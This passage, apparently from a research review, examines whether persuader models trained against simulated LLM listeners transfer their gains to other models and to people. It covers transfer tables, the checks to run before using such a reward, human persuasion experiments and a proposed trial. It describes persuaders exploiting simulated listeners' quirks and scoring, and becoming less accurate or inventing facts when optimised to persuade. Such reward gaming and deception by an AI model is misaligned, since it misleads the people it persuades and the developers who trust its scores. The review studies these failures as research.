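| Llama-3.1-8B | Bayesian only | 0.406 | 0.257 |
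| Llama-3.1-8B | Mixed | 0.455 | 0.440 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Bayesian only | 0.397 | 0.204 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Mixed | 0.443 | 0.344 |
| Mistral-7B | Bayesian only | 0.445 | 0.419 |
| Mistral-7B | Mixed | 0.456 | 0.390 |

Variety among the listeners clearly helped Llama and Qwen, especially with the court-based listeners, but Mistral did slightly worse with the court-based ones. GPT-5-mini still played the listeners, so the court-based values make only the audience's parameters more realistic.

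The mixed audience was still credulous, since a shift of 0.455 leaves the average listener 95.5% sure of guilt. Llama's mixed-audience persuader shifted the listeners told to follow Bayes' rule by 0.491, almost the maximum. Rational listeners whose starting belief was correct would not move on average, so the instruction evidently didn't make GPT-5-mini discount what a biased speaker chose to tell it.

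Using several different models as listeners would stop a persuader from relying on one model's quirks. It would help less with mistakes that the models share, and the models in Chen and colleagues' forum experiment often shared mistakes.

### Checks before using the score as a reward

The evidence so far suggests several checks a developer could run on a simulated audience before training a persuader on it. An audience that passes them wouldn't make the persuader honest, so a penalty on dishonest tactics would still be necessary.

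- Show people and the simulated audience the same set of messages about one claim, and check whether the average opinion shifts put the messages in the same order. The messages should be as similar to one another as a persuader's attempts in training are.
- Send in the naive persuader. It should finish last, or close to it, against persuaders that give real arguments.
- Ask about facts that no message can change, such as race or last month's plastic use. The answers after two different messages should differ no more than the answers from two runs of the same message.
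- Reword the claim and reverse it. This shouldn't change the effect of an argument much more than it does with people.
- On questions with known answers, try to talk the audience out of right answers as well as wrong ones. An audience that almost always gives in, or never does, is unsuitable for training.
- Present the same arguments in different orders and compare the final opinions. Some difference is fine if people show a similar one.
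- Repeat the comparison with people during training, using the persuader's latest messages, which may exploit weaknesses that ordinary arguments don't reveal.

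## Whether the gains carry over to other models and to people

A persuader that has learned only the quirks of the simulated listener it trained on should be no more persuasive to other listeners than it was before training. The easiest way to check is to have it argue with a different language model. Several researchers have done this, but tests on people are much rarer.

### Other models as listeners

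Han and colleagues trained all their persuaders against Qwen2.5-7B, then tested them on other models too. The table shows average opinion shifts in points out of 100, across their three collections of claims. They tested only the Qwen persuaders on the last two listeners.

| Persuader | Qwen2.5-7B (training) | Llama 3.1 | Phi-4 | Qwen3-Next-80B | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, untrained | 8.44 | 5.38 | 21.47 | 2.53 | 4.80 |
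| Qwen, reinforcement learning | 14.70 | 12.88 | 16.21 | 7.67 | 10.87 |
| Qwen, ToMAP | 19.19 | 11.25 | 21.99 | 12.08 | 10.79 |
| Llama, untrained | 10.07 | 7.85 | 19.19 | – | – |
| Llama, reinforcement learning | 19.03 | 17.66 | 28.61 | – | – |
| Llama, ToMAP | 23.83 | 18.86 | 30.35 | – | – |

Most of the gains carried over. Ordinary reinforcement learning added 7.5 points to the Qwen persuader's shift on Llama 3.1, slightly more than the 6.3 points it added on the persuadee used in training.

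Phi-4 is the exception, because ordinary reinforcement learning made the Qwen persuader 5.3 points less effective on it, with a loss on all three collections of claims. ToMAP, which also gives the persuader information about the listener's likely objections, only brought it back to about where it had started. But the Llama persuader gained 9.4 points on Phi-4 from the same training against the same persuadee, so the Qwen persuader must have picked up some habit that the Llama persuader didn't. That habit may be repetition, since ordinary training made the Qwen persuader repeat itself and ToMAP didn't, but nobody has tested this.

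ToMAP's advantage over ordinary reinforcement learning carried over less reliably. For the Qwen persuader, the advantage was 4.5 points on the training persuadee and 4.4 on Qwen3-Next-80B, but there was none on Llama 3.1 or GPT-4o-mini. This may be because the part of ToMAP that estimates the listener's attitudes was trained on Qwen2.5-7B's ratings, which probably match the attitudes of another Qwen model better than those of a model from a different developer.

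An average over several listeners can hide such differences. Han and colleagues report that the Qwen version of ToMAP was on average 39.4% more persuasive than GPT-4o across Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 3.1 and Phi-4. On Phi-4 alone, GPT-4o was more persuasive, with a shift of 24.2 points compared with 22.0 for ToMAP.

Cheng and You trained a small Llama persuader against Llama-3.1-8B and tested it on two other models. The table compares its average gains on their seven-point scale after three rounds with those of DeepSeek-R1, a much larger persuader without this training.

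| Listener | Untrained | Trained with PPO | Trained with GRPO | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (training) | 0.21 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 1.27 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.34 | 1.67 | 1.58 | 1.81 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 1.06 |

Training helped the persuader more with Mistral-7B than with the listener it was trained on. Cheng and You take such results as a sign that the persuader didn't just learn to exploit one model. That seems right, although the improvement with Qwen2.5-7B was tiny.

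Mistral-7B is also very easy to persuade, which makes weak persuaders look better than they are. DeepSeek-R1's lead over the PPO persuader was 0.89 points on Llama-3.1-8B but only 0.14 on Mistral-7B. After a single message, the two persuaders scored almost the same on Mistral-7B (1.48 and 1.45). A developer who tested only on that model might conclude that a persuader with 3 billion parameters was nearly as good as one with 671 billion.

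### The same rules with a different model

Liu and colleagues trained their PROBE-RPO persuader against Qwen3-14B, then had it argue 60 of their test scenarios with Qwen3-14B and two other models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Haiku 4.5. GPT-5.6 Luna fully accepted the persuader's proposal in 75% of the scenarios, Qwen3-14B in 52% and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 45%. None of the three untrained models they used as rival persuaders did better than 38% with any listener.

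This comparison didn't include the untrained Qwen3-4B, the model the persuader was trained from, so the results don't show exactly how much training helped with the new listeners. It probably helped a lot, since the untrained model won only 5% of the full set of scenarios with Qwen3-14B, and the trained one beat much larger models with both new listeners.

The trained persuader's lead also depends on whether conditional acceptances count as successes. With Claude Haiku 4.5 as the listener, the trained persuader and GPT-5.6 Luna both reached 77% when these were included. The trained persuader led on unconditional acceptances because it more often got the listener to drop the condition.

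The listeners who were hardest to persuade differed depending on which model played them. Of the 20 people who felt that the proposal threatened their identity, 13 accepted when Qwen3-14B played them and six accepted when Claude Haiku 4.5 did. Of the eight people with conflicting wishes, one accepted with Qwen and four with Claude. These numbers are small, but the written profiles were identical, so a persuader's success with simulated "people who feel threatened" may reflect the model more than it reflects such people.

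All three listeners also followed the same step-by-step procedure, given in their prompt, for deciding when to accept. For example, the listener should accept a reasonable request once every meaningful concern is resolved, and end the conversation if the persuader's last two messages added nothing new. A persuader can learn to satisfy this procedure and then succeed with any model that follows it. Many people have no such procedure, and someone whose stated objections have all been answered may still say no.

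### Why success with several models is weak evidence about people

Language models from different developers learn from much of the same internet text, and most then get similar training to be helpful and follow instructions. Some also learn from other models' output. If this makes them more likely to agree or to accept certain kinds of argument, a persuader can exploit the same weakness in all of them.

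A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose that each of $n$ models misjudges an argument's effect on people by some amount, and that any two models' errors have a correlation of $\rho$. If all the errors are equally large on average, the models together are worth only

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, ten models are worth 1.8 independent models, and no number of them would be worth more than two. The real correlation is unknown, but it probably isn't zero. In Chen and colleagues' forum experiment, the models agreed with one another more than they agreed with the people they were playing.

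Training a persuader against one model can make it worse at persuading another, as the Qwen persuader's decline on Phi-4 shows. There is therefore no reason to assume that gains will carry over more easily to people.

### A warning from general assistants

In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained a model with simulated users and then tested it with real people, though the model was a general assistant rather than a persuasive one. They trained copies of the same small assistant, changing only the simulated user. One simulator was a language model instructed to play a user. Another was the same language model fine-tuned on messages real users had written to chatbots.

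In each training conversation, the simulated user had a goal, such as getting a text rewritten more concisely. Two other language models scored the conversation from 0 to 10, and the researchers used GRPO to adjust the assistant based on the scores. They then asked 283 people to talk to the resulting assistants and say which they preferred.

The assistant trained with the role-playing simulator earned higher scores in training, but people preferred it to the untrained assistant only 50.6% of the time, about what chance would produce. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator won 58.1% of comparisons with the untrained assistant and 57.3% of comparisons with the assistant trained with the role-playing simulator.

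Suh and colleagues attribute the failure to the role-playing model's predictable, well-organised behaviour. Real users skip steps, rephrase things confusingly and get frustrated, so an assistant trained without such behaviour may handle it poorly.

The problem also appeared in tests without people. Assistants trained on role-playing simulators did much worse when they talked to the fine-tuned simulator, whereas the assistant trained on the fine-tuned simulator also did well with role-playing simulators. A persuader's success with a listener fine-tuned on human replies may therefore be better evidence that its gains will carry over to people than success with several more role-playing models. None of the transfer tests of ToMAP, PROBE-RPO or Cheng and You's persuaders used such a listener.

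Using a larger model to play the user helped only if that model had learned from people. The table shows how often the trained assistant beat the untrained one on WildBench, a set of tasks from real users. Other language models judged the results.

| Simulated user | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Role-playing Qwen2.5-14B, simplest version | 55.4% |
| Role-playing Qwen2.5-14B, real first messages and personas | 61.3% |
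| Role-playing Qwen3-32B, real first messages and personas | 63.3% |
| Fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B | 67.9% |
| Fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B | 68.4% |
| Fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B | 75.0% |

More realistic role-play helped, but even the largest role-playing model was a less useful simulator than the smallest fine-tuned one. The choice of simulator mattered most in open-ended tasks such as creative writing, and made no clear difference in maths or coding. Persuasion is closer to the open-ended tasks, because whether an answer is good depends on how the other person reacts.

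The simulator's flaws might do more damage in persuasion training than in the assistants' training, where the simulator only played the user and separate models gave the scores. A simulated persuadee usually provides the score as well, so a persuader can also earn reward by exploiting how the persuadee reports its opinion. On the other hand, a persuader that argues for one claim may have less to learn about its audience than an assistant, which has to satisfy users with all kinds of goals.

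### The missing human test

Han and colleagues, Cheng and You, Wei and colleagues, and Zeng and colleagues all trained persuaders without testing them on people. Liu and colleagues list the lack of human evaluation among their limitations. Randomised trials of simulator-trained persuaders on people are hard to find, and there may be none yet.

Indirect evidence gives some reason to doubt that the gains carry over to people. Cheng and You cite earlier work by Anthropic researchers in which a model's ratings of the persuasiveness of arguments correlated poorly with human judgements. Raifer and colleagues' automated travel agent did slightly better than a crude rule with simulated customers, but not with real ones.

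Simulated data can still be useful alongside human data. Adding simulated players to human records helped Shapira and colleagues predict people's choices. A persuasive model might similarly benefit from practice on simulated listeners if human data corrected what it learned.

### A reward learned from people

The closest large test used feedback from people rather than a simulated audience. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with statements about an issue, exchanged two to ten messages with a model, and rated the statements again. The researchers compared these final ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

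To make the models more persuasive, the researchers trained a reward model, which predicts how much a reply would change someone's opinion. They built it by fine-tuning a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations with participants in the first experiment. At each turn, the persuader wrote at least 12 possible replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. The researchers tested the reward model on participants in the later experiments.

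This differs from the training of ToMAP or PROBE-RPO in two ways. The opinions came from people, and the persuader's weights didn't change, because the reward model only chose among replies that the persuader could already write. Choosing the best of $k$ replies is also a limited form of optimisation. It can move the distribution of replies away from the original by a KL divergence of at most

$$\ln k - \frac{k-1}{k}$$

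which is about 1.57 for 12 replies and 2.05 for 20. Reinforcement learning has no such built-in limit, so it could find more effective replies, or exploit more of the reward model's mistakes.

Even so, the reward model raised the persuasive effect of two open Llama models by an average of 2.32 points. The smaller one, Llama-3.1-8B, went from about 6 points above the control group to about 9, which made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. This increase of roughly half is in line with the 51% that Hackenburg and colleagues report as the largest gain from post-training.

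The gain was much smaller for commercial models such as GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, at 0.63 points on average. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models write more consistent replies, which leaves the reward model less variation to choose from.

They also fine-tuned the Llama models on 9,270 highly persuasive conversations, but this added only 0.26 points, which was not statistically significant. Han and colleagues likewise gained much less from fine-tuning persuaders on successful simulated conversations than from reinforcement learning. Copying past successes therefore seems to work poorly with both audiences.

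People in these conversations who initially disagreed with the persuader moved by 15.2 points on average, relative to the control group. That is within the range of simulated shifts that Han and colleagues report for listeners who also started out opposed. A simulated shift of 15 points therefore isn't implausibly large in itself, but the topics, persuaders and scales differ, so this doesn't show that the simulated listeners were realistic.

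### More persuasive and less accurate

Hackenburg and colleagues also used one language model to pick out 466,769 checkable claims from the conversations, and another to search the web and rate each claim's accuracy from 0 to 100. On a sample of 198 messages, the second model's ratings had a correlation of 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers. Overall, 81% of the claims scored above 50, which the researchers counted as accurate.

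The table shows how persuasion and accuracy changed together, both in percentage points.

| Change to the persuader | Persuasive effect | Share of accurate claims |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model, open Llama models | +2.32 | −2.22 |
| Fine-tuning on persuasive conversations, same models | +0.26 (not significant) | +4.89 |
| GPT-4o of March 2025 instead of August 2024 | +3.50 | −12.53 |
| Llama-3.1-405B told to invent information | −0.73 (not significant) | −2.51 |

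The first row matters most for training because the persuader became less accurate even though its reward came from real people. Replacing simulated persuadees with people would therefore not be enough to keep a persuader accurate.

The likely reason is that people respond to the amount of information. The experiments used eight prompts, each encouraging a different approach, and the most effective was an instruction to provide facts and evidence. It moved people by 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 for an instruction only to be as persuasive as possible. Across the prompts, each additional checkable claim was associated with another 0.30 points of persuasion.

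Models made more mistakes when they tried to provide many facts. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation with the information prompt, and 62% of them were accurate. With the other prompts, it made fewer than ten, and 78% were accurate.

To estimate what a persuader designed for maximum effect could do, the researchers used a statistical model to find the 500 conversations likely to be most persuasive. These moved people by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 on average. They contained 22.1 claims each, of which 29.7% were inaccurate. That is six or seven inaccurate claims per conversation, compared with about one in the average conversation.

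After accounting for the total number of claims, Hackenburg and colleagues found no evidence that inaccurate claims made messages more persuasive. The instruction to invent information didn't increase persuasion either, but that test was weak because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. A much more dishonest persuader might have had a different effect.

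False information was associated with more success in Wei and colleagues' trials, but the simulated juror was guaranteed that the evidence was true, and voters have no such guarantee about what a chatbot tells them. A persuader trained on a trusting listener could learn to invent facts that do little to persuade people but still mislead those who believe them.

### Tactics that may not carry over

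The experiments with people also suggest which lessons from simulated listeners are likely to be useful. Cheng and You found that evidence was among the most common strategies in their models' messages, and that training led their persuader to include more information. This should work on people too if the information is relevant.

Asking about the listener's concerns is less certain to work on people. The PROBE-RPO persuader begins with an open question about them in about 80% of conversations. In the experiments with people, one prompt told the model to use deep canvassing, which means drawing out and listening to the other person's views before arguing. The model persuaded people significantly less with this prompt than with the basic one. However, Hackenburg and colleagues studied political issues, whereas Liu and colleagues simulated decisions such as whether to adopt a new hospital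 protocol. Feeling understood may matter more to a doctor who is asked to give up a protocol than to a paid survey participant, who may just want to hear the argument.

Tailoring the message to the listener had only a small effect on people. The researchers gave the persuader the participant's initial rating and explanation. In later experiments, they also used details such as age, education and political party to train the persuader or the reward model. These methods added an average of 0.43 points, and never more than 1. In ToMAP, information about the listener added about 4.5 points on the persuadee used in training.

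The comparison isn't exact, because ToMAP updates its estimate of the listener's objections throughout the conversation, while a list of personal details stays the same. Being able to respond does seem to make a model more persuasive to people. Conversations with GPT-4o were 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message it had written, and for GPT-4.5 the difference was 52%. Hackenburg and colleagues note that this conflicts with a smaller study by Argyle and colleagues. A model that can read its listener's replies may already get most of the benefit of adapting, even without a separate module for it.

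### A trial that could settle the question

A decisive trial would randomly assign people to talk with one of three persuaders built from the same base model: the untrained model, a version trained on simulated persuadees, and a version trained on human data. A control group would talk to a model about something unrelated. All three persuaders would argue for the same claims, none of them used in training, and the conversations would have the same maximum length.

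The two trained persuaders should differ only in where their reward came from. If one used reinforcement learning and the other chose among 12 replies, nobody could tell whether the method or the audience had caused a difference in results. The persuader trained on human data could use reinforcement learning with a reward model like that of Hackenburg and colleagues. They trained theirs on 56,283 conversations, which took roughly 8,400 hours of people's time, based on the nine-minute average in their experiments. They have published their replication materials, which might save others some of that work.

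The number of participants depends on the smallest difference the researchers want to detect. For two groups of equal size, the number needed in each is

$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of people's ratings and $\delta$ is the difference between the groups. The value 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level, and 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size. With a standard deviation of 25 points and a difference of 3, this gives about 1,090 people per group.

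Smaller differences require far more people:

| Difference to detect | People per group |
|---|---|
| 3 points | 1,090 |
| 2.32 points (the reward model's gain on the Llama models) | 1,820 |
| 1 point | 9,810 |
| 0.63 points (its gain on commercial models) | 24,700 |

The trial should therefore use a small open model, for which the gain from human data was largest. Adjusting for people's initial ratings would also reduce the 1,090 to 1,090 × (1 − 0.8²), or about 390, if the initial and final ratings had a correlation of 0.8. Without this adjustment, comparing all three persuaders with one another would raise the 1,090 to about 1,450, if the researchers applied a standard correction for three comparisons.

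With 1,090 people per group and no adjustment for initial ratings, the margin of error on the difference between the simulator-trained persuader and the untrained one is about 2.1 points either way. A measured difference of zero would therefore be compatible with a 2-point gain from training, but it would rule out the 10-point gains that persuaders have made on simulated listeners.

More participants can't make up for having only one training run. Two persuaders trained in the same way can differ by chance, and everyone who talks to one of them is exposed to the same luck. If $m$ is the number of runs and $\tau$ the standard deviation between them, the variance of a group's average is

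$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n} + \frac{\tau^2}{m}$$

Suppose results vary between training runs with a standard deviation of 2 points. With one run of each method and 1,090 people per group, the standard error of the difference between the two trained persuaders would be 3.0 points, so a real difference of 3 points could easily go undetected. With five runs of each, the standard error would fall to 1.7. The researchers should therefore train each persuader several times and divide the participants among the resulting models.

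They could also save an early version from each simulator run and test it on some of the participants. If the early version persuaded people better than the final one, but the final one scored higher with the simulated persuadee, the later training optimised something that doesn't persuade people.

A first experiment could skip training. The untrained persuader would write 12 replies at each turn, and either a simulated persuadee or the human-trained reward model would choose which to send. A third group would get a reply chosen at random. This wouldn't show what long training does, but if the simulated persuadee chose no better than chance, there would be little reason to train a persuader on it.

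The researchers would need to measure opinion shift and also check every persuader's claims, since a model trained on simulated listeners might persuade as well as one trained on people but invent many more facts. They should tell participants beforehand that an AI will try to change their minds, and correct any false claims afterwards.

Studies with people should also ask participants for their opinions again later. A month after talking to GPT-4o, people still showed between 36% and 42% of the original effect. A simulated persuadee gives its final opinion as soon as the conversation ends, so training on it can't favour arguments whose effects last.
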